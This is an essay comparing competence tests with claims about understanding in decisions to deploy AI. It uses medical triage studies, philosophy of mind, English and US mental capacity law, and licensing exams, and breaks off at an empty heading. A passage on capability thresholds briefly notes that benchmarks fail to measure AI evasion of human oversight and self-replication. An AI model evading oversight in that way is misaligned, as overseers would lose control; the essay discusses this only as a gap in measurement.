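# Competence tests versus claims about understanding in decisions to deploy AI

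## What a competence test and a claim about understanding each tell a regulator

Before an AI system does consequential work, such as advising patients or driving a car, someone has to decide whether to allow it. A regulator, the developer or the institution that will use the system may make this deployment decision, which covers a specific task in a specific setting. People who argue about these decisions appeal to two kinds of evidence. The first is performance on a test of the task, which a regulator can turn into a competence standard, the minimum performance that a system or person must show before doing the work. The second is an understanding claim, a claim that the system does or does not grasp what its inputs and outputs mean, beyond how well it performs. On the competence-only view, competence standards should decide deployment and understanding claims should play no part.

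Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a medical triage assistant, a program that judges from a person's symptoms how urgently they need care and recommends what to do, may tell people to stay at home without a clinician checking the advice. OpenAI launched a consumer product close to this, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports a test by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, who gave the product 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Among the cases that physicians had agreed were emergencies, it under-triaged 52%, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Such an error can lead to a patient's death, whereas recommending more urgent care than needed mostly wastes money and staff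 time.

A regulator could refuse permission on that result alone, without knowing how the system works inside. Newer models have done better on other cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), which covers respiratory complaints, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of all responses but in 8% of the high-risk ones. The high-risk figure was 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Whether 8% is good enough depends on the comparator, meaning whoever the regulator judges the system against. Trained nurses may also misclassify a substantial minority of patients, according to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026).

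The statement "the assistant doesn't really understand illness" includes no error rate and nothing to compare the assistant with. The Mount Sinai researchers also found that ChatGPT Health sometimes described the danger correctly in its written explanation and then advised the patient to wait, according to the digital-health site DHInsights. It did this with a patient whose symptoms were consistent with early respiratory failure. But an error rate leaves out this mismatch between explanation and advice. Whether ChatGPT Health understood the case depends on which of three things "understand" means.

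### Three senses of "understanding"

**Meaning or conscious grasp.** In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by shape alone. He follows the rules to decide which symbols to hand back when others are passed in. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the symbols they pass in as stories and questions, and the ones he returns as answers. With good enough rules, his answers match those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer running the program has nothing he didn't have in the room.

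The best-known objection is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still understand nothing. Defenders of the objection can reply that two systems would then be in one head, but Searle thought this begged the question. He later put his conclusion in terms of consciousness and of intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

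A regulator doesn't have to settle whether the triage assistant understands. Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so accepting his argument gives a regulator no reason to expect more mistakes from the assistant.

A claim that a system has an internal model of the subject is about the mechanism that produces its answers. At one extreme, that mechanism could be a giant lookup table that pairs every possible input with a stored reply, as in a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Ned Block. At the other, the system works out its replies using compact internal structures that correspond to things in the world. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models contain some such structures. They distinguish three tiers of understanding: concepts, facts that connect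 concepts, and principles that unify many facts.

One example of a concept inside a model comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, in another language or in a picture, and that reached full strength only for that bridge. Because this might have been a statistical coincidence, they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. The model then declared that it was the bridge, which showed that the pattern was one of the causes of what the model wrote. The matching claim about a triage assistant would be that it has an internal representation of respiratory failure, and that this representation is activated by many different descriptions of the condition and drives the recommendation.

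Unlike Searle's, this sense of understanding has consequences for behaviour. But Beckmann and Queloz stress that the sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude ones, such as memorised fragments and shallow word associations. A model could represent respiratory failure very well and still produce a particular piece of advice through one of the crude mechanisms.

**Observable abilities.** When teachers say a student understands a topic, they mostly mean she can explain it, apply it to a case and transfer it to an unfamiliar problem. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a framework of this kind for machines, in which what a claim of understanding means depends on the questions asked and the answers and explanations required. Mental capacity law also uses a short list of abilities that an assessor can check. In this sense, a claim about understanding is a competence claim about a wider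 set of tasks, and a system can have some of the abilities without the others. ChatGPT Health could explain the danger of respiratory failure but failed to apply the explanation, and experiments have also found models failing to use concepts they can define.

### From Turing's test to the debate about language models

The idea of replacing a question about minds with a test is as old as the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

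Turing compared the imitation game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his sample dialogue, the examiner asks a machine whether "a winter's day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet, and then whether Christmas isn't a winter's day too. Turing's test therefore includes follow-up questions that the candidate couldn't have prepared for, which makes it more demanding than a fixed list of items. But it is a poor model for a competence standard because the game rewards resemblance to a person, and a triage assistant that perfectly resembled an average person would be dangerous.

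In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) argued from Turing's work that a perfect computing machine doesn't need to know what arithmetic is. Nature has many similar cases. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, without understanding why this works. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension", but he wrote that as the competence "grows and grows", it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that it contains no comprehension at all. That is nearly the opposite of the phrase's current use as a verdict on AI. He thought comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of parts that comprehend nothing. Supporters of the competence-only view can cite him for the claim that good performance doesn't require a prior grasp of the subject, but not for a sharp line between competence and comprehension.

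Language models made the question of whether machines can understand a dispute among engineers. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) described the field as evenly divided. In a survey that year of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

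Mitchell and Krakauer's most useful example for a regulator concerns BERT, an early language model. On one benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule), each item gave a short argument and two statements, and BERT had to pick the statement that fitted the argument. It came close to human performance. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When researchers altered the items so that those words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Scoring well by exploiting an accidental pattern in a test is called shortcut learning. Mitchell and Krakauer warned that larger models could absorb patterns too subtle for people to notice, so a test that works for humans may not work for machines.

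They were writing about GPT-3 and PaLM, so their list of abilities that models lacked describes systems of that generation. The debate has also changed since then. Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanisms within one model do a given task, rather than whether models as a class understand. Similarly, Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that behavioural scores are limited evidence of intelligence and that researchers should study the underlying mechanisms. The older debate about whether machines understand also continues. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) returns to Searle's argument, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) attacks the habit of describing computers in mental terms at all.

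### The competence-only argument

That continuing disagreement is where the case for ignoring understanding begins. It runs as follows.

1. Experts dispute whether AI systems understand anything, and nobody can measure understanding directly.
2. The harm a system does depends on its behaviour.
3. A regulator can test behaviour on a defined task.
4. Behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use.
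5. So the regulator should test the task and leave understanding claims out of the decision.

Premise 1 is true of understanding in Searle's sense. It is weaker if understanding means having internal models, because researchers can partly observe and alter these, though Beckmann and Queloz concede that this research still has little agreement on its basic concepts and methods. The premise is false if understanding means observable abilities, but that hardly hurts the argument, because the regulator can test explaining and transferring too. Premise 2 holds if "behaviour" includes how people respond to the model. The Mount Sinai researchers cite evidence that patients act on a model's medical advice whether or not the advice is good.

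The argument depends most on premise 4, which is easy to leave unstated. BERT's first score was an accurate record of its behaviour on the test but a bad guide to what it would do once the wording changed. An understanding claim in the second sense can help here, since philosophers commonly hold that understanding is what lets someone cope with new circumstances. "It has an internal model of the illness" is partly a prediction about how the system will handle patients who weren't in the test.

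A defender of the competence-only view has a good reply, which is to test the new circumstances too. Researchers exposed BERT's shortcut by writing a better test, without looking inside the model. But somebody first had to suspect that the word "not" was a cue, and a regulator can't write items to exclude a shortcut that nobody has thought of. So the argument succeeds against claims about understanding in Searle's sense, but it doesn't show that evidence about mechanisms is worthless. It shows only that such evidence must improve predictions about use to be worth considering. That evidence couldn't replace the test either, because good and crude mechanisms exist in the same model.

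### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists have long had terms for the ways a test can mislead. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. Predictive validity is the degree to which its scores forecast performance in real use. (Measurement theorists often count the second as one kind of evidence for the first, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) does, but a regulator has reason to keep them apart.)

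Suppose every emergency description in a triage test happens to contain the word "sudden" and no other description does. A program that only looks for that word gets full marks, so the test has poor construct validity because it measures word-spotting. The score would still predict performance well, by luck, if real patients nearly always wrote "sudden" in emergencies and never wrote it otherwise. If the test's makers rewrote the items to remove the clue, the test might measure what they say it does, which is the recognition of urgency from a clinician's tidy summary. It might still predict performance badly, because a frightened person typing at night leaves out much of what the clinician would have included.

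A test's accuracy score also depends on its mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), six models together reached 89% accuracy, but 25 of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 50%. Suppose a hypothetical assistant misses half of all emergencies and gets every other case right. It would score 75% on a test with that mix. Among actual users, where its mistakes would do harm, it would score 97.5% if one in twenty had an emergency, even though it would still miss half of the emergencies.

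Published benchmark scores may not measure what they are said to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same stated subject ranked the models similarly. For safety subjects, the agreement was often weak. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark for social bias, resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias result, so a regulator who reads a high score as a sign of fairness may be looking at a measure of reasoning. Correlations can't prove this, but they are a good reason to check what the benchmark measures.

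When a validity claim uses the word "predictive", it also matters what is being predicted. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a group of economic benchmarks does not reflect a distinct ability of its own, but that several underlying abilities predict scores on those benchmarks better than one general index does. This result is about predicting benchmark scores, whereas a regulator needs predictions about patients.

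For triage, those predictions are still limited. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and pooled four of them, finding that AI triage separated patients who became critically ill from the rest with an AUC of 0.874. AUC is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen critical patient above a randomly chosen non-critical one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the assistant needs a cut-off, not just a ranking, to decide whom to send home. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that a good AUC doesn't show that a system improves decisions at the cut-offs clinicians would use, improves patient outcomes, or is ready for use.

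Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. The best got 72.1% of synthetic cases right and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1% of 10,000 real ones. Because the existing algorithm may itself be wrong, the 16-point gap doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses on real cases. A more useful result is that, with a 5% error margin, the best model could decide whether there was an emergency for about half of users. On that evidence, Bontrup recommends against replacing existing triage software but thinks the models could help shorten symptom assessments. A competence test can support permission for a limited use like this one, which a yes-or-no answer about understanding can't.

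### Minimum standards and danger thresholds

Besides tests that a system has to pass, regulators and developers use tests in which a high score is a cause for concern. A capability threshold is a level of potentially dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back.

A regulator relying on a competence standard has to worry that a score is too high, because the system found a shortcut or the cases were too easy. With a capability threshold, the worry is that the score is too low. A triage test that underrates a good assistant deprives patients of a useful tool, but a hacking test that underrates a model may lead the developer to release it without the safeguards it needs. Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, therefore matters far more for capability thresholds, because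 a low score after a half-hearted attempt is weak evidence of safety. The claim that a model lacks understanding in Searle's sense is no reassurance either, since an attack works just as well if the program that wrote it understands nothing.

Public benchmarks are little help in assessing some of the abilities that matter most for these thresholds. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, sorted by the capabilities relevant to the EU AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31% concerned reliable performance. None of it concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

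## Mental capacity law in England and the United States

Doctors and courts often have to decide whether a person with dementia, brain damage or a mental illness may make a particular decision, such as refusing an operation. If the person has the mental capacity to make it, doctors must respect a refusal even when it may lead to death. Otherwise, somebody else usually decides. Supporters of the competence-only view could cite this law as a precedent, because it has largely replaced general judgments about a person's mind with a test of what the person can do.

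### Status, outcome and function

Before Parliament passed the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, the Law Commission (which recommends law reforms there) considered three approaches to capacity. The UK Supreme Court describes them in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021). Under the status approach, capacity depends on belonging to a category, such as an age group or a diagnosis. Under the outcome approach, it depends on what the person decides, so a patient whose choice conflicts with the assessor's values is incompetent by definition. Under the functional approach, which the court also calls the "understanding" approach, it depends on whether the person can make the particular decision. Roughly, they must understand its nature and likely consequences and be able to communicate a choice.

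The status approach is quick and still governs the voting age, but a diagnosis is a poor guide to what someone can do. *The MacCAT-T* (1997), which introduced an interview for assessing capacity, compared 40 patients recently hospitalised for schizophrenia or a related disorder with 40 similar people who had no mental illness. The patients did worse on average at understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the comparison group. A rule based on diagnosis would have stopped those patients from deciding for themselves. The outcome approach is flawed for a different reason, because it lets people decide only as long as the assessor agrees with them.

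Parliament chose the functional approach. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) describe the result as a test of the decision-making process itself.

### Sections 1 to 3 of the 2005 Act

Section 1 presumes that a person has capacity until someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help them decide, or merely because their decision is unwise. Anyone who decides for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider less restrictive ways of achieving the same purpose.

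Under section 2 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity in a matter if, at the relevant time, they can't make the decision for themselves because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A court first considers whether the person can make the decision, and it considers whether an impairment is the cause only if they can't. Age, appearance or a medical condition alone can't establish that someone lacks capacity.

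Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) explains what being unable to decide means. A person must be able to do all of the following:

1. Understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. It is enough to understand an explanation in simple language or pictures.
2. Retain that information, though a short time may be enough.
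3. Use or weigh it as part of making the decision.
4. Communicate the decision by any means.

The "use or weigh" criterion requires more than understanding. A person with severe anorexia may be able to explain accurately that refusing food will kill her, while her compulsion not to eat is so strong that this knowledge does not affect her decision. ChatGPT Health's failure with the patient in early respiratory failure was outwardly similar. It described the danger and then advised waiting.

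### The four abilities in American practice

American legal standards vary by jurisdiction, but they generally include four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso helped define from case law. Appelbaum's *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007) gives doctors questions for testing each one. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) tests the same abilities in a structured interview of about 20 minutes.

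| Ability | Example of a question or task | MacCAT-T points | Closest part of the 2005 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressing a choice | "Can you tell me what that decision is?" | 0–2 | Communicate |
| Understanding | Repeat in your own words what the doctor told you | 0–6 | Understand |
| Appreciation | "What do you believe is wrong with your health now?" | 0–4 | No separate item |
| Reasoning | "How did you decide to accept or reject the recommended treatment?" | 0–8 | Use or weigh |

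Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to oneself. A patient understands the information without appreciating it if she says correctly that untreated gangrene can kill but insists that her own black, infected foot is healthy.

In the interview, the assessor describes the patient's condition, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, and then asks questions about them. An adequate answer earns 2 points, a partial one 1 and an inadequate one 0. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that 76 people with the disease averaged 1.8 for expressing a choice, but 0.7 for understanding benefits and risks and 0.7 for comparing the options. A doctor who checked only whether they could express a choice would have missed most of their difficulty.

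According to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, the MacCAT-T manual gives neither a total score nor a definite threshold, and assessors have to combine the points with what else they know about the patient. Where someone does set a threshold, the choice affects how many people fall below it. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, which concerns consent to research, tried two sets of cut-offs on the same 37 people. Cut-offs derived from the scores of healthy people put 31 of them below the line on at least one ability, while cut-offs derived from expert judgment put 23 below it.

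### Re C and the problem of belief

The English case that did most to shape the functional test came before the Act. C was a 68-year-old man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia who had spent about thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon thought he would die without an amputation below the knee, and gave him at most a 15% chance of surviving with more conservative treatment. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one", according to *The Right to Choose* (1994). He agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, which worked. But the hospital would not rule out a future amputation, so he asked the High Court to forbid one.

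According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), the judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, divided the decision into three stages: the patient had to take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. C's own psychiatrist said that he couldn't decide for himself. Thorpe rejected her evidence, partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the immediate danger. He thought her belief that C would soon die had influenced her view of his capacity, which would mean she had judged his ability to decide partly by the expected outcome.

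An outside expert told the court that C could take in and retain the information, even if he didn't really believe it and couldn't evaluate it. The expert couldn't tell whether C's disbelief in the warning came from his illness, ordinary conviction, or both, but still thought him capable of deciding. Thorpe went further and found that C had understood the information and that "in his own way he believes it". He ruled that C had capacity and forbade amputation without C's consent, then or in future.

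That phrase is hard to turn into a test. C's answers could show whether he knew the odds, but whether he believed them was a matter of interpretation, and the expert and the judge described his belief differently. So a test of observable abilities still included a claim about understanding. The 2005 Act doesn't list belief as a separate stage, but assessors still face the problem under "understand" or "use or weigh" when a patient rejects the facts about his own body. American assessors face it under appreciation.

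### A Local Authority v JB and the list of relevant facts

The dispute in JB's case was over what he needed to understand. JB was a 38-year-old man with autism and brain damage linked to severe epilepsy, and he badly wanted a sexual partner. He understood the mechanics of sex, the risks of pregnancy and infection, and that he could say no. But he told a psychologist that a woman who had agreed to sex couldn't change her mind once it had started. If he lacked capacity, he would have to go without sexual relations, because nobody can consent to them on another person's behalf.

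In 2019 a judge declared that JB had capacity, holding that the information relevant to his decision didn't include the other person's consent. The Court of Appeal set her declaration aside in 2020. The judge had treated the decision as whether to "consent to" sex, but the court reasoned that JB wanted to initiate sex, so the decision was whether to "engage in" it. Anyone making that decision has to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must keep consenting throughout. The UK Supreme Court agreed in 2021. On the evidence available, it thought JB couldn't make the decision, but it sent the case back because the earlier hearings hadn't fully explored the point.

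The evidence about JB's mind barely changed between these rulings, but the result changed because the courts added a fact to the list of things he had to understand. His lawyers had objected that the Act exists to protect the person whose capacity is in doubt, and that protecting the public is the role of the criminal law. The Supreme Court replied that the foreseeable consequences of a decision include its consequences for other people. It also limited how much can be added to the list, since an assessor can't demand a more refined analysis than people with full capacity normally carry out.

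Doctors preparing a MacCAT-T interview face the same problem, because somebody must choose which facts to ask about. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR*, asked experts to choose for two Alzheimer's drugs. For one of them, lecanemab, the experts had to pick the two most important of 21 risks. In the first round, 12% of the 25 experts picked severe bleeding in the brain, which affected 0.7% of treated patients and 0.1% of those on placebo. In the second round, none of the 21 remaining experts picked it. They settled on reactions to the infusion and on brain abnormalities that cause symptoms such as confusion. Doctors would still have to tell patients about severe bleeding, but the interview wouldn't specifically check whether patients had understood that risk.

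A regulator who writes test cases for a triage assistant makes the same kind of choice. If no case involves a pregnant patient, a system that ignores pregnancy can pass.

### How far assessors agree

A functional test is fair only if the result doesn't depend too much on who carries it out. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease* (Marson, 1997), five experienced physicians watched videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Without knowing the diagnoses, each physician judged whether each person could consent to treatment. They agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about the patients. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.14 for the patients.

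The physicians in that study had no specific legal standards to apply, but those in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson, 2000) did. Five physicians watched interviews with 10 healthy people and 21 people with Alzheimer's disease about two imaginary illnesses, a cancer and a heart condition. They judged competency in each interview under several legal standards, then gave their own overall judgment. For the people with Alzheimer's disease, these overall judgments agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48.

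The legal standards probably explain some of the improvement, because physicians who apply different definitions of capacity will disagree even when they see the same thing in a patient. It is unclear how much they explain, because the studies used different patients and interviews. The later study also included 11 people with moderate disease, and physicians may find it easier to agree about more severe cases.

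Some abilities are also harder to judge than others. In the 2000 study, agreement ranged from 84% on whether a patient had made a choice to 67% on whether the patient appreciated its consequences. *Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults* (2007), a review of the research, also found that physicians agreed least about appreciation, and that they agreed most about understanding. Yet assessors can't leave appreciation out. Among patients with good understanding, Owen (2013) found that appreciation mattered more to capacity in a psychiatric setting and reasoning mattered more in a medical one.

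Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, as five physicians can share a mistake. According to the 2007 review, there is no generally accepted criterion for checking a capacity test. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence of construct validity, such as whether people with dementia score lower and whether different tests give similar results. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues' (2009) *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* used a senior psychiatrist's judgment as the reference. The psychiatrist identified 14 medical inpatients as incapable, apart from 38 who were unconscious or severely impaired. A standard questionnaire identified 5 of the 14 and experienced clinicians identified 8, but these figures measure error only if the psychiatrist was right.

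A regulator can check AI triage advice against later events, which no one can do with a finding of capacity. For example, a patient whom the assistant sends home may be admitted to intensive care the next day.

### Whether the standard should rise with the risk

James Drane, a medical ethicist, argued in the 1980s that the standard of capacity should rise with the danger of the patient's choice. Simple awareness and assent could be enough to accept a safe and effective treatment. A patient who would probably die by refusing one would have to show a much fuller appreciation of the situation and give reasons. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1989). An assessor can make two mistakes, taking a decision away from somebody who could have made it or leaving it with somebody who couldn't. The second mistake is worse when the choice may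 do more harm, so it makes sense to require a higher standard.

English judges have reasoned in a similar way. In *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)*, which concerned a woman who refused a blood transfusion under her mother's influence, Lord Donaldson said that capacity must be "commensurate with the gravity of the decision". Appelbaum also defends the sliding scale, and reports that many experts think it describes what courts do in practice.

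Critics, including the philosopher Mark Wicclair, object that a patient could be competent to accept a life-saving antibiotic but not to refuse it, although both decisions require the same facts and abilities. If only refusal triggers the higher standard, her capacity depends partly on her answer, which brings back the outcome approach. Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry because they treat capacity as a judgment about whether to leave a decision with the patient, and the balance of harms differs between accepting and refusing. An alternative that answers the objection better is to keep the required ability the same and ask for stronger evidence of it when the risk is high, for example through a second assessment. But this can't help much when assessors disagree about what the ability consists of, as they do with appreciation.

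The objection is much weaker for an AI system. A triage assistant has no right to make its own choices, so a regulator can raise both the standard and the amount of evidence required as the risk rises. The risk grid in the 2026 proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this idea to medical AI. The asymmetry also becomes sensible, and advice to stay at home should have to meet a stricter standard than advice to go to hospital, because wrongly telling a patient to stay at home can kill them.

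### The United Nations objection

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention rejected functional tests, along with tests of status and outcome, in its General Comment No. 1. It objected mainly that states use functional tests in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that assessors assume they can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind, then deny a basic right to anyone who fails. The committee wanted states to stop making decisions for disabled people and support them in making their own.

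This criticism is more recent than the thinking behind the 2005 Act. *Towards the Next Generation of Law* (2022) notes that people began to suggest capacity law was inherently discriminatory only after the Law Commission's final report of 1995. A barristers' article, 5SAH's *A gilded cage is a cage no less* (2015), called the Act incompatible with the convention.

JB's lawyers also relied on the convention. The Supreme Court answered that the need for a partner's consent applies to everyone in society, so JB faced no separate standard. 39 Essex Chambers' commentary *A Local Authority v JB* says that holding JB to the standard isn't discriminatory if it is one anyone should be able to understand.

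This answers only part of the objection. Under section 2, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment causes their inability to decide. A man with no impairment who shared JB's views about consent would have the same duty as JB and could be prosecuted if he acted on those views. But no court could find that he lacked capacity under the Act, so he could not lose the right to decide before he acted.

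Defenders of functional tests have a stronger practical reply. However much support they get, unconscious patients and some people with advanced dementia can't choose. Someone has to act for them, so the law needs a way to tell when this is necessary. The objection about judging other minds is harder to dismiss, given how poorly physicians agreed about appreciation.

### From patients to a triage assistant

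Capacity law supports the competence-only view less than it first seems to, because assessors do consider understanding. They break it down into abilities they can observe and examine those abilities in relation to one decision. A standard that counts how often an AI system's advice is right has more in common with the outcome approach, which Parliament rejected for people because they are entitled to make unwise choices. A triage assistant has no comparable entitlement to give unwise advice, so a regulator is free to judge its advice by results.

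The presumption of capacity shouldn't apply to AI systems either. Under it, many patients who can't decide go unnoticed. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients in which as many as 48% were incompetent to consent, while their clinical teams had identified only about a quarter of those. The law accepts such errors because wrongly taking away a person's right to decide is also a grave harm. Keeping an AI system out of use takes away no patient's right to decide, although patients may lose a useful service, so its developer should have to show that it is competent. The threshold should also be higher for an AI system. In Appelbaum's view, only people at the very bottom of the range of performance should count as incompetent, and nobody would accept medical advice from a system that performed only slightly better than that.

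C risked his own life by refusing an amputation, whereas an AI assistant's mistakes affect the people it advises. JB's case is closer to that of an assistant because the court considered harm to others, but it was still deciding how much control JB could have over his own life.

A regulator can borrow the distinction between understanding a fact and using it. Suppose a healthy adult tells the assistant that he bumped his head on a cupboard an hour ago. He has a small bruise and no other symptoms, and he takes no medicines. Advice to stay at home and watch for warning signs would be reasonable. If the only difference were that he took warfarin, which slows blood clotting and makes bleeding inside the skull more dangerous, he should go to hospital for an assessment.

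If the regulator asks what warfarin does to the risk of a head injury, a correct answer is evidence of understanding in the Act's sense. To test retention, the man can mention the drug in his first message and ask for advice several messages later. But "use or weigh" requires the recommendation to change when the fact changes. A correct explanation is not enough, because the system could give a perfect warning about warfarin and still advise him to stay at home.

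It helps to score the two versions as a pair, with credit only if the assistant gets both right. A program that sends everyone to hospital would get half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs, and so would one that ignores medicines and sends everyone home.

The assistant might still be reacting to the word "warfarin" alone, so the regulator should add two more versions. In one, the man's father takes warfarin but the man doesn't, and the advice should stay the same. In the other, the man can't remember the drug's name but says he takes "tablets to stop clots", and the advice should change. Tests like these can show which facts the advice depends on, but they don't settle whether the assistant believes anything. As with BERT's shortcut, someone also has to think of the fact to vary before it can be tested.

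## Professional licensing exams and the AI systems that passed them

A finding of mental capacity covers one decision, but a licence to practise medicine or law covers thousands of tasks, known as its scope of practice. Examiners never watched the holder do most of them. AI systems now pass the exams that doctors and lawyers must pass, often scoring higher than most people. Whether that makes a system fit for the work depends on what a licensing body can infer about a human candidate from an exam result.

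### What a licence certifies

A licence certifies that somebody has met the minimum requirements for safe practice, and the exam is only one of those requirements. American lawyers typically need at least seven years of higher education before they can sit the bar exam, according to Katz, Bommarito and colleagues' *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). American doctors need a medical degree, passes in all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and supervised hospital work. Licensing bodies also check character, for example by looking for a record of fraud. Licence holders then have continuing duties, such as protecting confidences and keeping up to date, and a regulator can suspend or remove people who break them. In California, the State Bar both grants law licences and disciplines lawyers, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026).

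Each part of licensing makes up for weaknesses in the others. An exam treats every candidate alike and can catch a graduate whose school was too lenient, but it lasts only hours (12, over two days, for the Uniform Bar Exam that many states use). A hospital supervisor sees a trainee handle real patients for months, but may be too kind to fail anybody. Neither reveals much about honesty, so there is also a character check. Discipline removes some of the people who should never have been licensed, and the risk of losing their livelihood gives the rest a reason to be careful. The exam can be short and narrow because the decision to license never rests on it alone.

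### How examiners set a pass mark

Many examiners use the Angoff method. A panel of experienced practitioners imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to practise. For each question, each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The examiners average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions:

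| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

The averages add up to 3.2 correct answers out of five, so the pass mark is 64%. Judge A alone would have set it at 68% and Judge C at 61%. On a longer exam with the same mix of questions, a candidate who scored 65% would therefore pass or fail depending on which judges set the mark.

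Many people who already do a job can fail a test with an Angoff pass mark. In *Chinese ICU physicians' knowledge of antibiotic pharmacokinetics/pharmacodynamics (PK/PD)*, 43% of 1,240 intensive-care doctors failed such a test on antibiotics. Pass marks also depend partly on policy. New York requires 266 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, while other states require 270. FindLaw reports that Washington State lowered its pass mark retroactively, so that people who had failed as far back as 2020 could apply again.

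The judges can imagine a borderline candidate because they have worked with trainees who were barely safe. They know roughly what such trainees get wrong and what else they can do. Nobody has comparable experience with borderline AI systems, so it is unclear what the pass mark means when a model reaches it.

### Whether exam scores predict practice

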